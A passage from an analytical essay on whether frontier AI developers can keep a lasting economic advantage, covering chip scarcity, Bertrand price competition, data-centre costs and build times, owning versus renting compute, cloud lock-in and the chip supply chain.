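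Narayanan and Kapur reply that the scarcity is temporary and that new data centres and better algorithms will relieve it. They compare the shortage to that of the early American railways, which earned an estimated 15 per cent a year on their capital until 1860 while demand exceeded capacity. Capacity then caught up, and many railway companies went bankrupt. AI chips have already been through one such cycle. In October 2024, Willison (*$2 H100s*, 2024) cited an analysis that found H100 rental prices had fallen from $8 an hour to $2 as a shortage became a glut. As late as autumn 2025, most observers expected rental prices to keep falling, but by May 2026 the price of a one-year contract had risen 40 per cent from its October low.

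This shortage may last longer, because this time the limit is how many chips the factories can make. Dwarkesh breaks the yearly tripling of computing capacity into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from factories switching capacity from phones and other devices to AI. The room to switch will start to run out by the end of 2027, when AI will use most of TSMC's most advanced production. Without that switching, capacity would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. A shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits will also limit new factories until at least 2030.

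Dwarkesh admits that forecasts of lasting scarcity have a poor record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, bet that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the 1980s, and lost. But even if chips became cheap in 2031, that would be too late to help a developer that ran out of money in 2028.

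## The view that neither protects its owner for long

The third view is that neither a data centre nor a frontier model gives its owner a lasting advantage, because several companies will have both and will compete the profit away. A developer that gets through the chip shortage may therefore still earn little from its model afterwards. Narayanan and Kapur made the fullest case for this view in July 2026. They expect AI to create enormous value, but think most of it will go to whoever owns the products and customer relationships built on the models.

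The slogan for this view, "We have no moat," dates from early April 2023, when Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, posted a memo on an internal system and colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau thought open-source developers would overtake Google and OpenAI. He argued that they could adapt Meta's leaked Llama model in an evening for about $100, and that Google could hardly keep secrets while its researchers kept leaving for competitors. He also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, and many customers still pay a large premium for closed models. Narayanan and Kapur's version of the view requires only competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,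 so it could hold even if free models do not win.

### Bertrand competition

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out what happens when companies sell identical goods and compete only on price. Suppose two developers have equally good models and each spends $2 to produce a million tokens. If one charges $5, the other can charge $4.90 and take every customer. The first then cuts its price to $4.80, and so on until both charge $2. Economists call this a paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit, though one might expect it to take many.

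For an AI developer, no profit on each sale means a loss overall. If *p* is the price of a million tokens, *c* the cost of producing them, *q* the number of millions sold and *F* the cost of developing the model, then

profit = (*p* − *c*)*q* − *F*.

Once competition has pushed *p* down to *c*, the developer loses *F* however much it sells.

Real markets rarely meet all of Bertrand's assumptions. Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling the output of AI models comes unusually close, for five reasons:

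- The leading models are much alike.
- Their developers have similar costs.
- Each developer can serve customers almost anywhere.
- Developers can change their prices freely and are unlikely to collude.
- Customers can switch at little cost.

### How well the conditions hold

At least three companies have kept models at the frontier, and public benchmarks let customers see how close those models are. Narayanan and Kapur contrast this with Apple, which sells ease of use and avoids competing on measurable performance. But customers respond strongly to differences in ability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed the models sold on the OpenRouter marketplace from February 2024 to October 2026. They estimate that an advantage equal to roughly a year's progress multiplies a model's share of usage by about fifteen. At that rate,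 even a four-month lead would multiply it by about two and a half.

A frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of the end of its launch period, and newer models from other developers take about four fifths of what it loses. Its revenue in dollars falls much less, because spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. Among frontier models still on sale after a year, median revenue had fallen by only 8 per cent.

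It is harder to show that developers have similar costs. Narayanan and Kapur argue that the leading labs spend similar amounts to reach a given quality because methods spread quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), an analysis of token prices, finds a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese firms and attributes it to differences in model design. But the price in Bertrand's model depends on the cost of producing tokens, not the cost of training. If one developer can produce a million tokens for $1 and its rival needs $2, the first can charge just under $2 and make almost $1 per million tokens. Unequal running costs would therefore protect only the most efficient seller.

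The third condition, Bertrand's assumption that each seller can serve the whole market, does not hold at the moment. The economist Francis Edgeworth later showed that prices can stay above cost when sellers have limited capacity, and Nishball and colleagues expect scarce computing power to have this effect. The condition would hold only once the shortage ended, as Narayanan and Kapur think it will.

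Developers rarely cut prices on models already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found a changed list price in only 3.5 per cent of weekly observations, and changes on heavily used models were as likely to be increases as cuts. The price of a given capability still fell by about 70 per cent a year, because new models offered more for the money. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, for example, came out in November 2025 at a third of its predecessor's price. Nishball and colleagues think the company's margin on Opus still rose because of better software and newer chips, whereas in Bertrand's model price cuts reduce the seller's profit until none is left.

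OpenRouter customers can switch models by editing one line of code, but few seem to choose on price alone. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model that costs 10 per cent more gets only about 7 per cent less usage, other things being equal. In Bertrand's model, the more expensive seller would lose all its customers. Customers probably respond to price more strongly than the estimate suggests, since expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss.

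Some customers also keep using the same model. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that about 40 per cent of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month. Most later groups left sooner. The study suggests that the early users stayed because they had built their systems around the first model that solved a difficult problem for them. OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch, so large companies that have tested their software with one model probably switch more slowly.

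This looks more like competition through replacement than a price war. A developer that stops improving its model will soon lose most of its market share, but one that keeps up can charge well above cost. Narayanan and Kapur could accept this, because they are predicting what happens after progress from ever-larger training runs slows. Nicolas is describing the period before then, when customers pay for whichever model is ahead. How long that period lasts may matter more than any of the five conditions, because a developer could make a great deal of money and win many customers before Bertrand's result applied.

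### More developers, but where are the customers?

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models they offered rose from 22 to 453. New companies can evidently enter the market, and some become leaders, since the number of companies offering the best quality at their price has risen from two to eight in about three years.

These figures count developers, not their customers, and the OECD says good data on market shares are hard to get. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two equal competitors to about five. But if Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86 per cent of corporate spending on AI, as Nicolas reports, the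 index for that market must be at least 3,698. The two sources must be measuring different markets, and the market with the most valuable customers looks much more concentrated.

### Railways, airlines and two exceptions

Narayanan and Kapur also look at six older industries that needed huge investment. In four of them (railways, electricity, telecoms and aviation), the companies that built the capacity ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, and most of the benefit went to the businesses that used that capacity. Telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the fibre boom of the late 1990s. Prices then collapsed and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Airlines typically make a net margin of 2 to 4 per cent.

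Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, prefers to compare AI developers with mobile operators rather than fibre companies. A fibre company spends most of its money on digging trenches, while mobile operators and AI developers have to buy more equipment as usage grows. Mobile traffic has risen by several orders of magnitude in twenty years and the industry now has revenue of about $1 trillion a year, but its share prices have stayed flat. Evans adds that such comparisons show what is possible but cannot predict what will happen.

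The two exceptions are cloud computing and the manufacture of the most advanced chips. Cloud companies escaped by becoming more like software companies. They sell databases and other services that customers' programs come to depend on, charge for moving data out, and offer discounts for committed spending. TSMC escaped by becoming almost the only company that can make the most advanced chips. Evans notes that the cost of a factory for such chips doubled about every four years, which reduced the number of makers from dozens to one.

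These exceptions weaken the claim that infrastructure offers no lasting protection, since AI developers depend on both industries. The history gives more reason to doubt the lasting advantage of model developers, and perhaps of neoclouds that do little except rent out chips, than that of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. TSMC's history also shows how rising costs could eventually leave one or two frontier developers with pricing power.

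Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, thinks the owners of AI infrastructure might keep far more of the gains than railways and power companies did. Those earlier companies failed to capture the value they created largely because regulators limited what they could charge. They also couldn't see which customers were using their services most profitably, and they had little ability to take over those customers' businesses. AI and cloud companies face no such price limits, can see which applications are growing, and already sell competing software.

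Regulation cannot explain every railway failure. Many American railways collapsed after the panic of 1873, well before Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, and the law had little effect for nearly two decades after that. Competition and overbuilding more likely caused those early bankruptcies. But regulation, which is Kshirsagar's explanation, better accounts for why railways that had merged into a few large groups still could not charge whatever they liked. If AI consolidates in the same way, the railways' history offers little reassurance unless regulators step in again.

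### What the investment would have to earn

Narayanan and Kapur use a short calculation to show that developers cannot make up for thin margins by selling more. They start from projections that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. If *I* is the investment, *T* the number of years in which to recover it and *m* the net margin, then

revenue needed each year = *I*/(*T* × *m*).

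Recovering $4 trillion of investment in five years requires $0.8 trillion of profit a year, or $16 trillion of annual revenue at a net margin of 5 per cent. Recovering $8 trillion requires $32 trillion of annual revenue, about a quarter of the world's annual output.

The margin affects the result most. Raising it from 5 to 20 per cent lowers the range to between $4 trillion and $8 trillion, while doubling the recovery period to ten years only halves the original range. Narayanan and Kapur chose 5 per cent because they expect competition to squeeze margins, so the result follows from their theory and is not separate evidence for it.

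It probably also overstates the problem. Companies normally calculate net margin after deducting depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of buildings and machines over their useful lives, so a company with a 5 per cent net margin is already recovering its investment. Revenue would have to cover depreciation of $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, running costs and a small profit. That is still an enormous amount for an industry in which Anthropic was earning about $46 billion a year at its second-quarter pace, but it is much less than $16 trillion.

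### Products that customers find hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur do not rule out lasting profits for AI developers. Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave. AI developers can try to do the same by moving from selling tokens to selling products and services. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic still earned most of its money from its programming interface in early 2026, but its coding product, Claude Code, was growing very fast.

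Suppose a company uses one AI assistant for two years. By then the assistant's maker holds a record of past conversations, an index of the company's documents, and workflows that staff have adjusted to their needs. A rival model might answer questions just as well, but moving everything else would be slow and risky. An AI agent that worked with every team would make switching even harder, because it would pick up knowledge that nobody had written down. Narayanan and Kapur describe such an agent as an employee the company could not fire. They see Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major developer.

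People can also become attached to a product without any technical reason. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested against its removal. When quality is hard to judge even afterwards, as with advice or writing, customers may stay with a supplier they trust, as they do with a lawyer. The OECD also suggests that worries about the security of AI agents could make switching harder and favour companies that can sell AI and security software together.

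Building these advantages won't be easy. Much of the data that would tie a customer to an AI developer sits in systems run by Salesforce, Workday and SAP. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT did not become popular, and experienced corporate buyers will insist on being able to take their data elsewhere. Many are also reluctant to let developers train on it. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) describes growing resistance from large customers, including a complaint by Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, that it was unclear how developers would protect companies' intellectual property. But Narayanan and Kapur point out that a developer may need only one willing customer in each industry to start learning from such data.

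Microsoft and Google have a head start because they can add AI to office software that companies already pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic have to win those customers separately while renting computing capacity from the same rivals. A newcomer with both a large data centre and a frontier model would still have to win those customers. Narayanan and Kapur say competition authorities have so far concentrated on chips, clouds and models. They want governments to set rules on moving data and connecting rival products before customers become locked in.

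### Could one developer pull away?

The main exception would be a developer whose AI improved itself so quickly that nobody else could keep up. *The warring states period frontier labs edition*, an essay for investors, makes the same exception and otherwise predicts that the lead will remain contested. Narayanan and Kapur call such a breakaway highly implausible and add that many policymakers and investors are unwilling to bet on it. Their reluctance is a good reason to plan for other outcomes, but it doesn't make a breakaway less likely.

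AI already does a large share of the research work at OpenAI, so the possibility is not far-fetched, but faster research alone would not overturn the argument. If all the leading developers speed up together, they will replace one another's models sooner. For the argument to fail, one developer would have to keep improving its models faster than the others could copy them.

OpenRouter's data give some indication that no developer has yet pulled away from its rivals. If one had, its older models would lose customers mainly to its own new releases. Zhang and colleagues attribute only a tenth to a third of older models' decline to the same developer's newer models, and most of the rest to rivals' models.

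## Whether data centres and cloud services can be duplicated with money

When Anthropic (2025) announced that it would put $50 billion into American data centres, it owned very little hardware. A year later it was using the world's largest AI data centre, owned by Amazon, and part of the second largest, owned by SpaceX. Money can evidently buy a developer access to hardware. Whether a newcomer could do the same depends on what the money buys, how long the work takes and who is willing to guarantee the loans.

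### What a gigawatt costs

Published estimates of the cost of data centres range from about $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, partly because some count only the power used by servers and others count the power used by the whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, electrical equipment, construction labour and land. A site that draws one gigawatt in total costs closer to $30 billion, because some of its power goes to cooling and other overheads and it therefore holds fewer servers.

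The brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). At $5.9 million for each rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, that pays for about 5,900 racks, or one for every 170 kilowatts. Each rack draws only about 130 kilowatts, so Bernstein is probably counting the whole site's power, which is typically 1.3 times what the computing equipment draws. If so, its estimate comes to about $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power, almost the same as Epoch AI's. Nvidia's estimate is $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thinks refers to later, more expensive chips.

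Bernstein's shares, applied to its $35 billion, give this breakdown:

| Item | Share of cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| CPUs and storage | about 4% | $1.5 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |
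| Everything else, including the building | about 25% | $8.8 billion |

The contracts for Anthropic's expansion help check the cost per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and about $15.2 billion to build five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The loans therefore come to at most $34.5 billion per gigawatt for the machines and $10.6 billion for the sites, or about $45 billion together. The sites probably cost somewhat more, since developers usually add their own money. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a similar cost for construction without the chips in America, $8 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, and about $6 billion in China.

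### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI measures a data centre's construction time from when a company visibly clears land or begins to build until the site's total power reaches a gigawatt. It dates these events from satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2025, construction times for the sites it tracked ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including forecasts for unfinished sites. These times mostly exclude finding a site, negotiating for power and applying for permits. A newcomer with only money would therefore usually need longer than the one to two years that people often quote.

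The quickest builder, xAI, projected that Colossus 2 in Memphis would take 12 months to reach a gigawatt. It began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site had 490 megawatts of IT power in early April 2026 and 946 megawatts by the middle of June, at a cost of $35.8 billion. Adding Epoch AI's usual 40 per cent for overheads gives a total of about 690 megawatts in April and 1,320 in June. The site therefore passed a gigawatt 13 to 16 months after work began, later than xAI projected.

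Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, if a company takes one year to match today's largest site, the record will be 2.3 times higher when it finishes. If it takes two years, the record will be 5.3 times higher. To catch up, a newcomer has to plan for a site several times larger than any now running.

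The sites under construction suggest that the record will rise more slowly than before. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Those two figures imply that the record will double in about 16 months, unless someone starts a larger project that can finish sooner. Epoch AI expects about four fifths of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

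Governments also have to keep up with rising costs. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. They think small and middle-sized states can realistically build the capacity to run models, but not to train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

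### What newcomers bought, borrowed and rented

Five projects show how differently newcomers have obtained capacity:

| Project | Who provides it | Who uses it | Size and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Built for xAI; now Anthropic | 100,000 H100-equivalents, September 2024; 200,000, February 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI, now part of SpaceX | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 239 MW, October 2025; 946 MW, June 2026 |
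| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW, November 2026 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Crusoe (developer) and Oracle (cloud) | OpenAI | 824 MW, November 2026 |
| Five Fluidstack sites | Several developers, with Fluidstack as tenant | Anthropic | 1,428 MW financed |

Only xAI built and owned its machines. It put its first cluster, Colossus 1, in a disused appliance factory, so it did not have to construct a building. Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 as the world's largest AI data centre by September 2024, about a year and a half after Elon Musk founded the company. This is the best evidence that a newcomer can duplicate the physical plant. But Musk could raise more money than almost any other founder, and the largest data centres were much smaller then. Colossus 2 already has more than ten times the computing power Colossus 1 had when it opened.

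Anthropic relied on other companies' balance sheets. A company created to finance the TPUs borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent interest on $24 billion of that debt, and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom's promise does not cover, which is repaid last.

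The five sites work in a similar way. At Lake Mariner in New York, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion and is putting up the buildings. Fluidstack, a neocloud, will rent them for at least ten years and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to step in if Fluidstack defaults, but lenders still wanted 7.75 per cent interest, perhaps because they worried about construction delays.

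Epoch AI concludes from these deals that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Lenders agreed to much of the financing early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply. The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, instead calls capital the primary bottleneck. Both could be right about the companies they have in mind. Anthropic had the backing of Broadcom and Google, which both earn more when customers install more TPUs. A newcomer without a supplier's backing would have to borrow on worse terms, if it could borrow such sums at all.

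CoreWeave shows that a newcomer can build a large cloud business when its customers give it credibility. It began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. By the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres, according to its 2025 prospectus. It leased most of the buildings and borrowed against its chips and its customers' contracts. Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue. In November 2025 CoreWeave had the customers and the money, but it cut its revenue forecast because an outside developer was late in delivering a data centre.

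Hyperscalers can also face delays in getting capacity. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

### What money does not speed up

A data centre opens when its slowest part is ready. Suppose a company needs 12 months for the building, 9 for the chips and 36 for a grid connection, and can work on all three at once. Even if it paid heavily to halve the construction time, the data centre would still take 36 months to open.

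A large grid connection is often the slowest part of a data centre to obtain. The utility has to study how a new load the size of a city would affect its network, and may then have to build substations and transmission lines that need their own permits. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double what they use now. But its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, as reported by Asianet Newsable, warned that grid delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging were holding the industry back. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what those grids can support, and the IEA does not expect companies to build them all.

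A company can avoid the wait by generating its own electricity. xAI powered Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. But other companies want turbines for the same reason, and buyers have to queue for them. By Bernstein's figures, turbines and transformers together make up about 11 per cent of a site's cost, so paying double for both would raise the total by only about 11 per cent. A rich newcomer therefore has good reason to outbid others for a place in the queue. This would delay another buyer, and the supply of turbines would not increase until manufacturers had expanded their factories.

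Skilled workers are scarce for a similar reason. Anthropic expected its $50 billion project to create 2,400 construction jobs and about 800 permanent ones. High wages can draw electricians from other projects, but several gigawatt sites are competing for the same people, and an American electrician usually trains for four or five years.

Money can buy a site where another company has already waited for the power connection. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which are developing three of the five Fluidstack sites, became known for mining Bitcoin and had large power connections before AI companies wanted them. Epoch AI points out that such a site differs from empty land because the buyer also gets finished connection work, permits, equipment and a builder with a schedule. Using several developers also let Anthropic and Fluidstack work on five sites in parallel. However, such sites are limited in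 number, and newcomers can't use the ones that market leaders have already signed up.

Contracts can give a misleading picture of capacity. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity with power and permits. Rolfes thinks Anthropic has more room for error than smaller labs because it uses so many providers. Local opposition to data centres has also grown, and developers cannot always overcome it by spending more.

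### Cloud services are more than machines

A data centre is only part of what most customers get from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Suppose a retailer keeps its stock records in a cloud company's own database. It also uses the same company's identity system to control which employees can see them, its security tools to detect intruders, and its worldwide network to make the website load quickly everywhere. To leave, the retailer would have to copy its data, rewrite programs that depend on features of that database, set up every permission again and test everything while keeping the shop open. A competitor would need good versions of all these services, and a record of reliability that takes years to build, before the retailer would consider moving.

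Money can duplicate the part of the cloud that frontier developers need far more easily than the part that ties ordinary companies to it. Frontier developers write most of their own software and mainly want many chips that work together, so a newcomer can serve them without offering anything like Amazon's range of services. SpaceX did this when it started renting machines to Anthropic less than two years after xAI switched on its first cluster, and CoreWeave entered the business in much the same way.

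Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of what British customers spent, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. The CMA blamed technical differences between clouds, the fees that providers charge for moving data out, and Microsoft's practice of charging more for some of its software when customers run it on a rival's cloud. It recommended considering both companies for strategic market status. The action so far has been narrower. The case that Hale describes concerns Microsoft's business software, though it could still affect the cloud market if it changes the software's licence terms.

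The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits the fees for switching cloud providers to the cost of the move and, as adopted, bans them from 12 January 2027. Providers may not require more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. A customer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of sending data between them.

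These rules will probably help less than they seem to, because the fee is often the smallest part of the cost of switching. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out of a cloud costs $50,000. If ten engineers then spend six months rewriting the programs, at $200,000 a year each, their work costs $1 million. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dropped the data charge in 2024 for customers leaving for good, but the CMA still found very little switching a year later.

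### How many clouds the developers use

Anthropic's securities filing shows how widely a developer can spread its purchases. As of the amendment of 10 November 2026, the company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). An amendment eight days earlier set minimum payments for the three big cloud companies: about $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. Together, these made up about 31 per cent of its commitments at the time, by Sean's calculation. Anthropic also has deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

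To use all this, Anthropic needs to run its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. It wrote its own software to decide which jobs go where, and says this took "years of significant investment to build". A newcomer could sign the same contracts and still be unable to move its work between suppliers for some time.

Anthropic has many suppliers but still depends on them. It warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and might "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also learn about its business from its orders. SpaceX, another competitor, signed agreements with Anthropic in May 2026 and can end them with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under those agreements, so it could lose a great deal of capacity within three months.

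Counting Anthropic's cloud providers also understates its dependence on Google. Google designed the TPUs that Anthropic is leasing with Broadcom's support, and it guarantees the rent at the Fluidstack sites. A dispute between Google and Anthropic could therefore affect capacity outside Google's own data centres as well.

OpenAI has diversified in a similar way. In October 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft, which gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first. A week later OpenAI announced a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. It already had contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave. Both leading developers have therefore replaced a single main cloud with several, which is good evidence that they can substitute one supplier for another. However, they did so when every supplier already wanted them as customers, and a newcomer would have less to offer.

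Anthropic now wants to deal with fewer intermediaries. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases computing equipment and dedicated data centres, while outside partners find the land and power and manage the buildings. In September 2026 it was in early talks to rent up to a gigawatt from a developer that the investment firm Apollo controls, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*. Anthropic still owns little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

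### Owning against renting

Epoch AI calculates that a large American cloud company pays about $8.5 billion a year to own and run a data centre with a gigawatt of IT power. This includes electricity, staff, taxes, the return investors expect, and the cost of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. Electricity is a small share, about $0.6 billion, because the machines are so expensive. Amodei estimates that a developer pays $10 billion to $15 billion a year to rent a gigawatt.

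The owner pays nearly the full amount even when the machines stand idle, while somebody who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used. If *O* is the yearly cost of owning and *R* the cost of renting all year round, owning becomes cheaper once the share of hours in use exceeds

*u* = *O*/*R*.

With *O* at $8.5 billion and *R* at $12.5 billion, the break-even point is 68 per cent. A developer that can keep the machines busy for more than about 250 days a year should own them. Idle machines use less electricity than busy ones, but allowing for that changes the break-even point by only about one percentage point.

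The useful life of the chips makes a much bigger difference. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning at about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts only three:

| Cost of owning, per year | Rent of $10 billion | Rent of $12.5 billion | Rent of $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion (seven-year life) | 70% | 56% | 47% |
| $8.5 billion (standard assumption) | 85% | 68% | 57% |
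| $13 billion (three-year life) | Renting always cheaper | Renting always cheaper | 87% |

A newcomer would also pay more interest than a large cloud company. The two rates in Anthropic's TPU deal were 5.75 and 8.5 per cent. If a newcomer financed $30 billion of equipment at the higher rate instead of the lower one, it would pay about $0.8 billion more in the first year, which would raise the 68 per cent to about 75 per cent. This is probably near the upper end of what a guarantor saves a borrower, because the lenders who charged 8.5 per cent were also last in line for repayment.

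Frontier developers can keep their machines busy more easily than most companies because they can run experiments when customer demand is low. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). By this reasoning, Anthropic ought to own much of its capacity, and it does expect "long-term economic advantages" from Anthropic Direct.

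Nobody can rent a gigawatt of capacity by the hour. Suppliers want commitments lasting years, and a developer that must pay for every hour saves nothing by leaving machines idle. It then pays $12.5 billion for capacity that costs its owner $8.5 billion. In return, it avoids some of the risk that the chips will become outdated, though a five-year lease leaves it with much of that risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers, unlike Anthropic, can leave at any time. Ordering too little capacity is also dangerous. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic did not have enough capacity.

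The main reason to rent may be that the machines already exist. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows Anthropic's capacity going from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026, far more than any company has managed to build at one site in a year. Google's reported deal with SpaceX, which works out at $10.8 billion a year for 110,000 GPUs, suggests how much that speed can be worth. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 cost $9.1 billion to install, including their share of the site. If the chips Google is renting are similar, ten months' rent would cover the whole cluster, and owning would have been cheaper even with the machines idle four fifths of the time. Google has the money and engineers to build data centres, so it is presumably paying to avoid the wait.

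## Whether the specialised chips can be replaced

Nvidia is much easier to replace than TSMC. A company can design its own accelerators instead of buying Nvidia's, but it usually has to order them from the same factories. TSMC makes the logic circuits for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips. Even Google, which has designed its own accelerators for more than ten years, reportedly still rents GPUs from SpaceX.

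### From a design to a finished accelerator

Engineers design an accelerator's circuits in specialised software, a market in which three companies hold 74 per cent by Akimitsu's figures. TSMC then builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, using machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest patterns. Memory makers separately stack thin memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers data fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Advanced packaging then mounts the logic chip and the HBM side by side, with thousands of tiny connections between them.

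The table lists the suppliers at each step, with an example of how long it takes to add another:

| Step | Suppliers | Time a new supplier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and many others | Google built and installed its first TPU, which only did inference, in 15 months; two to four years is more usual |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC makes most AI chips; Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories | Rapidus, founded in Japan in 2022 with technology from IBM, planned mass production for 2027 |
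| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT, founded in China in 2016, has spent years trying to catch up with these three |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC has about 90 per cent; Amkor, ASE and Intel are alternatives | Amkor began building a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and expected production in early 2028 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML only | ASML took 13 years to get from a prototype in 2006 to mass-produced chips in 2019 |

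Most of these companies had a head start. Amkor already packaged chips elsewhere, and Rapidus had government money as well as IBM's help. A newcomer with only cash would probably take longer.

Chip manufacturing is slow to copy partly because small errors compound. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of the chips will work. If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, 90 per cent will. Manufacturers improve their success rate by making many wafers and finding out what went wrong. A newcomer with identical machines therefore starts with more waste and higher costs, which deters the customers whose orders would help it improve.

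Companies with experience in a related business still face this problem. Samsung had led the memory industry for decades, but it reportedly didn't win Nvidia's approval for its most advanced HBM3E chips until September 2025, about a year and a half after SK Hynix began shipping HBM3E.

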